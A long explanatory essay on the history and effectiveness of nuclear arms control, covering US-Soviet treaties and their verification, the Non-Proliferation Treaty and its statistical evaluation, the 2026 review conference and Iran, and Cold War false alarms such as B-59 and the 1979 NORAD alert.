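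Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, the veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. This would have disarmed the United States first and left it relying on Soviet courts to punish Soviet violations. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think the Soviets did not expect anyone to accept the proposal. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

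The Soviet Union had good reasons to distrust the plan. The United States could keep making bombs for most of the transition and could abandon the process once it had learned where Soviet mines and laboratories were. The Authority would answer to a United Nations in which America's allies had most of the votes. Inspectors could also help an enemy choose targets, and the Soviets had reason to fear an attack. Before 1949 several American generals wanted to use force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening it with war.

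A better plan would probably have failed too. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and he objected to foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb." Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, and Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required major concessions. In September 1945 polls, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon have it.

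The underlying problem was what Zaidi and Dafoe call the transparency-security trade-off. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb, and better drafting could not have solved that problem in 1946.

The American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test, and to more than 10,000 in 1959.

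### Limits between rivals, 1963 to 2010

In 1972 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the plan's failure as a lesson for American negotiators preparing for talks with Moscow. By then the two governments were pursuing a much less ambitious goal than international ownership. Each would keep its weapons but limit a few things that the other could check.

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked |
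|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing. It set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow | Operators sent regular test messages |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Its own air samples, seismographs and satellites |
| SALT I, 1972 | The number of launchers for long-range missiles, for five years | Its own satellites |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences: two sites per side, one after 1974, with 100 interceptors each | Its own satellites |
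| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Satellites, and inspectors at bases and factories |
| START, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers | Satellites, inspectors, and shared data on forces and missile tests |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Satellites, shared data, and up to 18 inspections a year |

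The hotline was a response to the Cuban missile crisis, during which some messages between the two leaders took many hours to arrive. The test ban grew out of both the crisis and public alarm about radioactive fallout. It greatly reduced the fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because both countries kept testing underground and conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

SALT I (named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) worked without inspectors because satellites could photograph missile silos and submarine yards. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. But satellite photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I limited launchers, not warheads. The number of warheads grew rapidly in the 1970s as both countries fitted several to each missile.

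Satellites could also catch cheating, but stopping it could take years. In 1983 the United States spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, at a site where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and tore the radar down.

The INF Treaty covered missiles on trucks, which are much harder to count from space than missiles in silos. Banning the whole class made checking easier, since a single forbidden missile would prove a violation. The treaty also required inspectors, whom Soviet leaders had resisted for decades but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. American inspectors worked for years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

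By the time of New START, inspectors could check the number of warheads on a missile without learning how the warheads worked. They chose a missile at a base, the host crew removed the nose section and put covers over the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector. This was a practical answer to part of the problem that negotiators had failed to solve in 1946. Reaching it took about forty years of smaller agreements, and it applied only to deployed weapons. No treaty has limited the warheads either country keeps in storage.

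### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, went further on paper than any of the nuclear treaties because it banned the development, production and stockpiling of an entire type of weapon. But it had no inspectors and required no exchange of data. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

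The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation in 1992.

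Verification does not clearly explain why some treaties work and others don't, because biological weapons are also much harder to check than nuclear ones. The same fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax, and a satellite photograph of the building will not show which. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it thought inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. Negotiators had faced the same trade-off between inspection and secrecy in 1946, when the United States was the side proposing inspections.

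The convention does show that a government's signature is weak evidence of what it is doing, and that a large secret programme can survive for more than fifteen years even in a country that foreign intelligence services watch closely.

### Which conditions mattered

Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that rough parity might have made a bargain possible in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Parity did help with numerical limits. Serious talks on missiles began only at the end of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union was catching up. But the two countries agreed on the test ban in 1963, when the United States had roughly 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. A ban on an activity doesn't require the two sides to agree on who may have more. Numerical limits can also last for a while between unequal powers, as those of the Washington Naval Treaty did.

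**Mutual vulnerability.** In 1946 the Soviet Union could not attack American cities with nuclear weapons, and Stalin seemed not to fear an American nuclear attack on his own. By 1963 each country could do the other terrible damage. All the agreements in the table came after that change, and the ABM Treaty deliberately preserved this mutual vulnerability by keeping missile defences small. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues similarly argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. Vulnerability was not enough by itself, however, since both countries were just as vulnerable when their talks collapsed in the early 1980s.

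The successful nuclear agreements limited objects that could be counted, while the Biological Weapons Convention did not. This condition also helps explain why the Baruch Plan failed in 1946, when there were no satellites and inspectors would have had to check mines and laboratories inside a closed country. Whether something is countable depends partly on the tools available and partly on what negotiators choose to count, and later negotiators chose silos and submarines because they could see them.

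A crisis can speed up an agreement that is already within reach. The Cuban missile crisis made the hotline and the test ban more urgent, and by 1963 the two sides had been discussing a test ban for years. But the Baruch Plan failed even though it followed the worst war in history and the destruction of two cities, and New START was agreed without a preceding nuclear crisis.

**Willing leaders.** Explaining treaties by the willingness of leaders can easily become circular, since the best evidence that leaders were willing is that they signed. The INF Treaty offers a fairer test. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, but the two countries signed the treaty in 1987. Both were vulnerable to attack and had roughly equal forces in both years. The biggest change was the Soviet leader. Gorbachev accepted inspections and gave up more than twice as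 many missiles as the United States. However, a leader's willingness to sign a treaty doesn't guarantee compliance, as Brezhnev showed when he agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention but did not obey it.

In this comparison, mutual vulnerability and countable weapons are the best-supported explanations for successful negotiations, though leaders also had to be willing to take advantage of these conditions. The evidence is thin because there are fewer than ten cases, almost all of them between the same two countries, and each agreement made the next one easier.

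### Did the treaties change anything?

Sceptics such as the strategist Colin Gray have argued that arms control is possible only when it is not needed. On this view, states agree to limits they already want, and when they want something badly, they refuse to limit it or cheat.

Nuclear arms agreements seem to have often constrained the countries that signed them only slightly. The test ban still allowed underground testing, and SALT I froze launchers just as warhead numbers were starting to matter more. The United States shut down its one permitted missile defence site in 1976, within months of completing it, because it was expensive and would not have stopped a large attack. When New START took effect in February 2011, Russia reported 1,537 deployed warheads, so it was already under the limit of 1,550.

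What a state wants depends on what it expects its rival to do. Two governments may each prefer a smaller arsenal if the other has one too, and a larger arsenal if they can't be sure the other will stay small. A limit that both can check lets them choose the smaller arsenals. In the late 1950s many American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own forces in response. Regular data exchanges and inspections make that kind of mistake much less likely, even if the limits allow large arsenals.

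The INF Treaty is the best evidence for the reply. Its signatories destroyed modern missiles they had only recently deployed. From 2014 onwards, the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and it left in August 2019. Later that month it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned, and in November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Both countries evidently had uses for such weapons, which suggests that the treaty had held them back for many years. The episode also gives Gray's view some support, because the restraint did not last once Russia wanted the missiles more than it wanted the treaty.

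The treaties formalised much that was already happening and changed some things. They came too late to explain why civilisation survived the early nuclear age, because by August 1963 the two superpowers already had more than 30,000 warheads between them and had been through their most dangerous crisis. After that, arms control may have lowered the risk of war, mainly by reducing surprises, but the Soviet Union and the United States avoided war both when talks were going well and when there were none.

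### After New START

New START outlasted the ABM and INF treaties, but its inspections ended before its limits did. The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea. But when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, he called it a bad deal and asked for a new and better one. That week the two governments agreed to reopen a high-level channel between their armed forces. Like the hotline, it may help in a crisis, but it does not limit either side's nuclear weapons.

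Informal restraint has worked before. SALT I expired in 1977 and the US Senate never approved its successor, SALT II, yet the United States and the Soviet Union said they would broadly respect the limits and mostly did so until 1986. Each then had only one rival to negotiate with. American officials now want to include China, which has refused to join talks on limits. China's arsenal is growing quickly but is still much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Three countries of unequal strength will find it harder to agree on numbers than two equal ones did.

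Mian, a Princeton researcher who wants nuclear weapons eliminated, thinks the current retreat from arms control exposes contradictions in using it to end the threat of nuclear war. The older agreements that remain, including the test ban, the hotline and the Biological Weapons Convention, do not limit the size of any nuclear arsenal. To track the size of each other's arsenals, Russia and the United States again rely on satellites. Satellites can count American missile silos, but they can't show whether each missile carries one warhead, as each has for the past decade, or the three it was built to carry.

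## Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

The treaties between Washington and Moscow dealt with existing arsenals, but in the early 1960s many officials worried at least as much about the arsenals that other countries might build. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then raised the top figure to 25. He was defending the test ban talks, and he attached a condition, "unless we are successful", that people who quote the forecast tend to omit.

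The forecast drew on a secret study that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had given Kennedy a month earlier. Carl Robichaud, who helps run a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons, describes the study in the magazine Asterisk. McNamara named eight states that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow as costs fell. The list was rather good. China tested a bomb in 1964, Israel had one by 1967, India tested one in 1974 and South Africa had built one by the early 1980s. But only two more states followed, Pakistan and North Korea, and South Africa gave up its weapons. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and nine still have them.

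The forecasters' main mistake was about motives. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build a bomb had yet resisted the temptation, though Canada, which had worked on the wartime bomb project, arguably had. Dozens of countries could build a bomb today, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, but few have.

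### The treaty's bargain and the inspectors

China's test surprised both superpowers and pushed them to work together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It recognises as nuclear powers the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised not to help anyone else get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to open its nuclear plants to inspectors, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

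This bargain was unequal, and the treaty was weak at first. France and China did not join until 1992, and several states with active weapons programmes refused to sign. The treaty was also set to last only 25 years, but its members made it permanent in 1995.

The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and their system, known as safeguards, resembles an audit. Each government declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. The operators keep accounts, and for any period the inspectors can work out:

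unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check a country's accounts of its nuclear material against their own measurements, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. A gap larger than the measurement error suggests that someone has taken material. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for a first bomb. Measurement is less likely to reveal a theft of that size at a big plant. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, 80 kg could go missing without exceeding the margin of error, so the seals and cameras matter as much as the measurements.

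Inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because making them takes large plants that are hard to hide. The weapon itself can be assembled in a small laboratory, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities in 2025, and that the agency drew conclusions about 179 states.

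Inspections of declared material can miss a secret weapons programme. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspection teams found a large secret weapons programme, some of it at Tuwaitha. CSIS cites experts who think Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test. Its quickest route to a bomb was to take uranium out of reactor fuel that the inspectors were already counting. The International Atomic Energy Agency had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but it had done little to look for anything Iraq had left out.

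In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Additional Protocol, under which a state reports much more about its research, factories and imports, and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary. About 140 states have accepted it, but Syria never did. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria had been building in the desert without the agency's knowledge.

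No country has built a nuclear weapon while under treaty inspections. The major qualification is North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985, argued with inspectors for a decade over how much plutonium it had made, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Why states stopped

Supporters of the treaty argue that it lets a government give up the bomb without fearing that its neighbours are secretly building one. It also made staying non-nuclear normal for a respectable state. The best examples are probably Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had thousands of Soviet warheads on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. All three gave them up and joined the treaty as non-nuclear states. But they also received money and security promises, and Moscow held the launch codes. Russia later broke its promises to Ukraine.

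Sceptics reply that states sign the treaty when they have already decided against the bomb. Argentina and Brazil fit that description, since they joined in 1995 and 1998, years after agreeing with each other not to build one. But Iraq, Libya and North Korea all had weapons programmes while they belonged to the treaty. Signing did not stop them wanting the bomb, though it did give other governments a way to find out about the programmes and legal grounds to object.

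South Korea and Taiwan, both US allies, gave up nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. South Korea started its programme in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw a division of its troops, and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Taiwan began its work after China's 1964 nuclear test and continued after ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. According to the essay on Minval, Washington pressed both with the promise of protection, access to markets and the threat to end military support. South Korea cancelled the French plant in 1976. Taiwan gave in during the 1970s, resumed some of the work, and gave in again in 1988 after one of its senior nuclear scientists defected to the United States.

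These two cases are the most convincing on record because each state first wanted nuclear weapons, then came under pressure from its patron, and then backed down. They also show that this method works only when the patron has a great deal of support to withdraw. The Soviet Union restrained its allies in a similar way.

Cost seems to stop only governments that don't want the bomb very much. Sweden studied the bomb from 1945 and could probably have had one by the mid-1960s, but it would have taken money that the armed forces wanted for aircraft and ships. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Minval gives cost as the reason that both Sweden and Switzerland went without the bomb. Pakistan was far poorer than either, but its leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said his people would eat grass if they had to. Technical difficulty stopped at least one government that did want the bomb. Libya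 bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, but it had never got an enrichment plant working by the time it gave up in 2003 under American and British pressure.

**Changes at home.** Argentina and Brazil had military governments, a long rivalry and nuclear plants outside international inspection. Both returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other. South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them up. It dismantled its six bombs as apartheid was ending and joined the treaty in 1991. Its government also had less to fear by then, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was over. Some historians add that white leaders did not want to hand the bombs to a black government. The political changes came at the same time as the improvement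 in security, so nobody can say which mattered more.

**Force.** Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. CSIS counts both raids as enforcement of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Syrian raid looks like a success, since no one has found signs that Syria tried again. The Iraqi raid is weaker evidence that force works, because Iraq then moved to a larger and much better hidden programme, which was ended only by a full-scale war over Kuwait ten years later.

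### The states that got the bomb anyway

Four states built nuclear weapons despite all this and still have them.

| State | Position on the treaty | First weapon | Why outsiders did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | By 1967 | France supplied the reactor, and from 1969 the United States tolerated a bomb that Israel did not announce |
| India | Never joined | Test in 1974 | Canada and the United States had supplied a reactor and its heavy water for peaceful use, before strict export controls |
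| Pakistan | Never joined | Tests in 1998, though it could probably have built a bomb a decade earlier | In the 1980s Washington needed its help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, left in 2003 | Test in 2006 | It had little trade to lose, China kept it supplied, and its artillery could hit Seoul |

Each of these governments faced an enemy it thought might destroy or break up the country, and none fully trusted an ally to prevent that. In three of the cases, a great power also had other priorities. The United States could have hurt Pakistan badly in the 1980s but chose not to.

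India's nuclear test did the most to strengthen the nonproliferation regime. It showed that a country could use civilian nuclear aid to build a bomb, and supplier countries responded by agreeing on which exports would require inspections. Treaty membership rose from 46 to 91 states by 1975. The CIA was still pessimistic that year and listed ten more countries that might acquire nuclear weapons.

### What the statistics can show

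Researchers try to avoid cherry-picking cases by comparing every country in every year. In 2004 the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way published a study of 154 countries from 1945 to 2000. They recorded whether each country was doing nothing, exploring the idea of a bomb, pursuing one or holding one, and estimated which conditions made it more likely to move up a stage. Lasting rivalries and frequent military disputes raised the odds, and an alliance with a great power lowered them. Economic growth raised the odds in poor countries but not in rich ones. Democracy made little difference, which casts some doubt on the usual explanation that Argentina and Brazil turned away from the bomb because they became democracies.

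Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) studied about half a century and looked separately at which states had nuclear weapons programmes and which had the weapons themselves. Security threats mattered for both, and technical capacity mattered for starting a programme. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to have programmes, but they found no sign that the treaty had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons worldwide. Both results could be true if most of the states that joined already didn't want nuclear weapons.

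That possibility is the central difficulty with this research. Suppose that 10 states out of 100 want the bomb and that the treaty has no effect on anyone. The treaty is signed by 85 of the 90 states that don't want the bomb and 5 of the 10 that do. Then 5 of the 90 members want the bomb, or about 6 percent, compared with 5 of the 10 non-members, or 50 percent. The treaty would appear to cut the risk ninefold even though it had no effect.

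Researchers can't fix this by asking governments whether they want the bomb, because a government that does has reason to deny it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* concludes that it may be impossible to measure the treaty's effect statistically. Countries did not join at random, and there is no world without the treaty to compare with ours. Weapons programmes are also secret, and only ten states have ever built a bomb, so new archival evidence that moves the start of one programme by a few years can change a study's result. Of 13 statistical studies that compared treaty membership with proliferation, six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

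In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who compiled that count, made the most serious attempt to get around the problem. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, from what is known about it. They then paired members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures, so that the countries in each pair differed mainly in whether they had joined. They estimated the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

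CSIS calls the study the best statistical evidence available and notes that an unmeasured factor would have to be very strong to reverse the sixfold difference. But a weaker one could still shrink it considerably, and the matching can't account for the obvious candidate, a secret wish for the bomb. The study also errs in the other direction. Export controls and fear of disgrace restrain countries outside the treaty too, so comparing members with non-members misses any effect the two groups share.

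Nicholas Miller (2014) argued that the record of sanctions is misleading in a similar way. Sanctions rarely stopped a weapons programme already under way, but successful threats would have kept programmes from starting at all. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in the most sensitive nuclear technology. In Miller's account, governments that depended on the United States then knew that seeking a bomb could bring sanctions, and most never started. Those that did start were isolated countries that sanctions could hardly hurt. This fits his data on countries from 1950 to 2000, in which states that relied heavily on the United States became less likely to begin a programme after the late 1970s.

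Outside pressure is the best-supported explanation for why states that wanted the bomb gave it up, based on Miller's results and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty probably helped by exposing cheating and giving the pressure a legal basis, but its separate effect is much harder to establish.

### How many there might have been

NTI campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, and its *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. It gives no calculation for this number, which seems too high. Reaching it would require most of the countries able to build a bomb to want one, and the histories suggest that many did not.

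A simple extrapolation gives a lower figure. Four states got the bomb in the 18 years before Kennedy spoke, or one every four and a half years. At that pace, another 14 would have got it by 2026, for a total of 18. Only six did, counting South Africa.

Going case by case gives a similar result. Outside pressure or force helped stop South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq, Libya and Syria from building nuclear weapons. If all five had succeeded, there would now be 14 nuclear powers. Libya might well have failed anyway, but a South Korean bomb would have made a Japanese one more likely, and an Iraqi bomb would have alarmed Iran and Saudi Arabia. A dozen to twenty nuclear powers is a reasonable guess for a world with no treaty and no outside pressure, but it is only a guess, because nobody knows how strongly one country's bomb would have pushed others to build their own.

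Fuhrmann and Lupu's rates can't narrow it much. Applied to the 185 or so members without nuclear weapons, they imply that about two states would pursue the bomb in an average year with the treaty and twelve without it. But most of those members, such as Iceland and Fiji, are very different from the countries in the matched pairs, and only about half of the states that have seriously pursued a bomb ever got one.

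Kennedy's warning therefore gives mixed support to the argument from survival. The danger was smaller than he feared, since most governments turned out not to want the bomb. It also shrank because other governments acted to reduce it, as he was urging them to. There was also some luck. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait before he had a nuclear weapon, and the war that followed uncovered a programme that inspectors had missed. If he had waited two or three years, Iraq might have become the tenth nuclear power.

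### The treaty in 2026

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference, which ended on 22 May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. The draft said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), American diplomats insisted on keeping those words, and Iran rejected them. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward.

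The dispute over Iran may have triggered the conference's failure without being its main cause. Russia, China and Iran also blocked a modest agreement on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Negotiators had already cut from the draft every expression of concern about North Korea's weapons and a direct call for talks to replace New START (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks the focus on Iran hides how poor the draft was. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that these conferences should stop concentrating on regional disputes, though it is hard to see how members could have set aside a war over what the treaty forbids.

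Review conferences for the Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and the treaty's obligations do not depend on agreed texts. A third failure in a row therefore seems less serious than Viet suggested in calling it "disastrous for this regime". What happens in Iran is a better test of whether the regime is holding.

Until June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily. Then Israel and the United States bombed several of them, and the agency withdrew its staff. Iran has since let inspectors back into its Bushehr power station but not the bombed sites at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz. A second war began on 28 February 2026. The heavy fighting wound down in April, but there is still no settlement. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according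 to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. If enriched further to the roughly 90 percent needed for weapons, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In a report of 13 November, the agency said it could not verify where the uranium was or rule out that some had gone to other uses. This does not prove that Iran is building a bomb, which it has long denied wanting, but the bombing has left outsiders knowing less about the programme than they did before.

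The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action has twice followed the agency's findings in the past 18 months. Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as cover. Soviet leaders had a similar fear of inspections in 1946, and Iran has more evidence for it. Other governments may also have noticed that Iran was bombed as a treaty member without nuclear weapons, while North Korea left, built them and has not been attacked. (Iran had, admittedly, enriched far more uranium to 60 percent than any civilian purpose could explain.)

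In November, Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November, the head of parliament's security committee said that withdrawal bills were ready and that parliament would pass one quickly once the state decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Iran would be the second country to leave, after North Korea, and the agency would lose its right under the treaty to look for the uranium.

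## Records of nuclear crises, false alarms and accidents

Nuclear weapons are still dangerous even though only nine states have them. Each owner has to prevent a mistaken launch or an accidental explosion every day, and the two largest owners have come close to both. Popular accounts of these near misses tend to go beyond the evidence, so it is important to distinguish what the documents establish from what people recalled later, and to identify what else would have had to go wrong to cause a disaster.

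### The submarine B-59, October 1962

President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962. On 22 October he announced the blockade and demanded that the missiles leave. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October, in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The day before the settlement was probably the worst of the crisis, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered the events that made it so. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. According to Minval, the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

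Meanwhile, American warships were hunting B-59, one of four Soviet diesel submarines on their way to Cuba. To make it surface, they dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades. They did not know that each submarine carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. B-59 had almost no battery power left and could not contact Moscow, and its crew were fainting in heat of more than 45°C.

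*U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) includes the American ships' logs and a Soviet planning paper that assigned one nuclear torpedo to each submarine. But the evidence that the submarine B-59 nearly fired its torpedo comes from men who spoke about it decades later and gave conflicting accounts.

The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio-intercept team on board. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, which the National Security Archive has translated, he said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper while the submarine was still under water and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Savitsky then consulted the brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, and the political officer, and decided to surface.

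Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced. An American plane flew over with searchlights on and guns firing, and Savitsky thought war had begun. He called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment blocked the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back. In the National Security Archive's version (2022), the order never reached the torpedo officer. Peace News, drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports that Savitsky did get below and give the order.

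Arkhipov is known to have spoken publicly about the incident only once, at a conference in 1997. According to *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said that the searchlights had blinded the captain, who "physically could not give any orders". He did not mention a nuclear order or his own part in preventing one, but he did say that a captain in that position could have dived by instinct and taken the gunfire to mean war. The report that the commanders drafted for Moscow in December 1962 left out the incident, and Burr and Blanton found that the other captains did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Several witnesses agree that Savitsky called for the torpedo, so he probably did, and Arkhipov probably calmed him down.

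Some barriers remained. The crew had to prepare the warhead. On another of the submarines, B-130, a security officer told his captain that he could not arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. On B-59 the captain also needed other officers' consent. But according to The National Interest's *Exposed*, two officers would normally have been enough, and Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard. If the torpedo had sunk an American ship, Kennedy would have had to choose a response, which Burr and Blanton think would have been nuclear.

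### The NORAD alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing the computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls the usual account, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, Hartinger, wrote that tests had failed to reproduce the fault and that the cause might have been a human error, a computer error or both.

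The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

The documents conflict on how much officers believed the warning. NORAD staff later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought it very probably false almost from the start. According to a more recent posting by the National Security Archive, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that after six minutes, satellites had not confirmed any launch.

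The most famous detail is a 3 a.m. telephone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. His military assistant reported 250 incoming missiles, then 2,200, and called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to wake Carter. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former aide, who heard it from Brzezinski. Kimball (2019) dates the call to June 1980, so it may have been about a different false alarm.

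Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators, set out what stood between a warning and a launch. Satellites looked for the heat of rocket engines and ground radars tracked the missiles themselves, so the two checked each other. Officers then assessed the data in up to three conference calls:

| Type of call | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
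|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers | 3,703 routine, and 147 on possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

The November alarm got as far as the second type. A launch would also have required officers to disregard sensors that had detected nothing, and Carter to give the order.

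The senators' procedure covered only the American side, however. Soviet officers might have seen American aircraft taking off and raised their own alert, which American sensors might then have picked up. When reporters asked about this in 1980, a defence official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported five American missiles to Stanislav Petrov's warning centre. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Soviet investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

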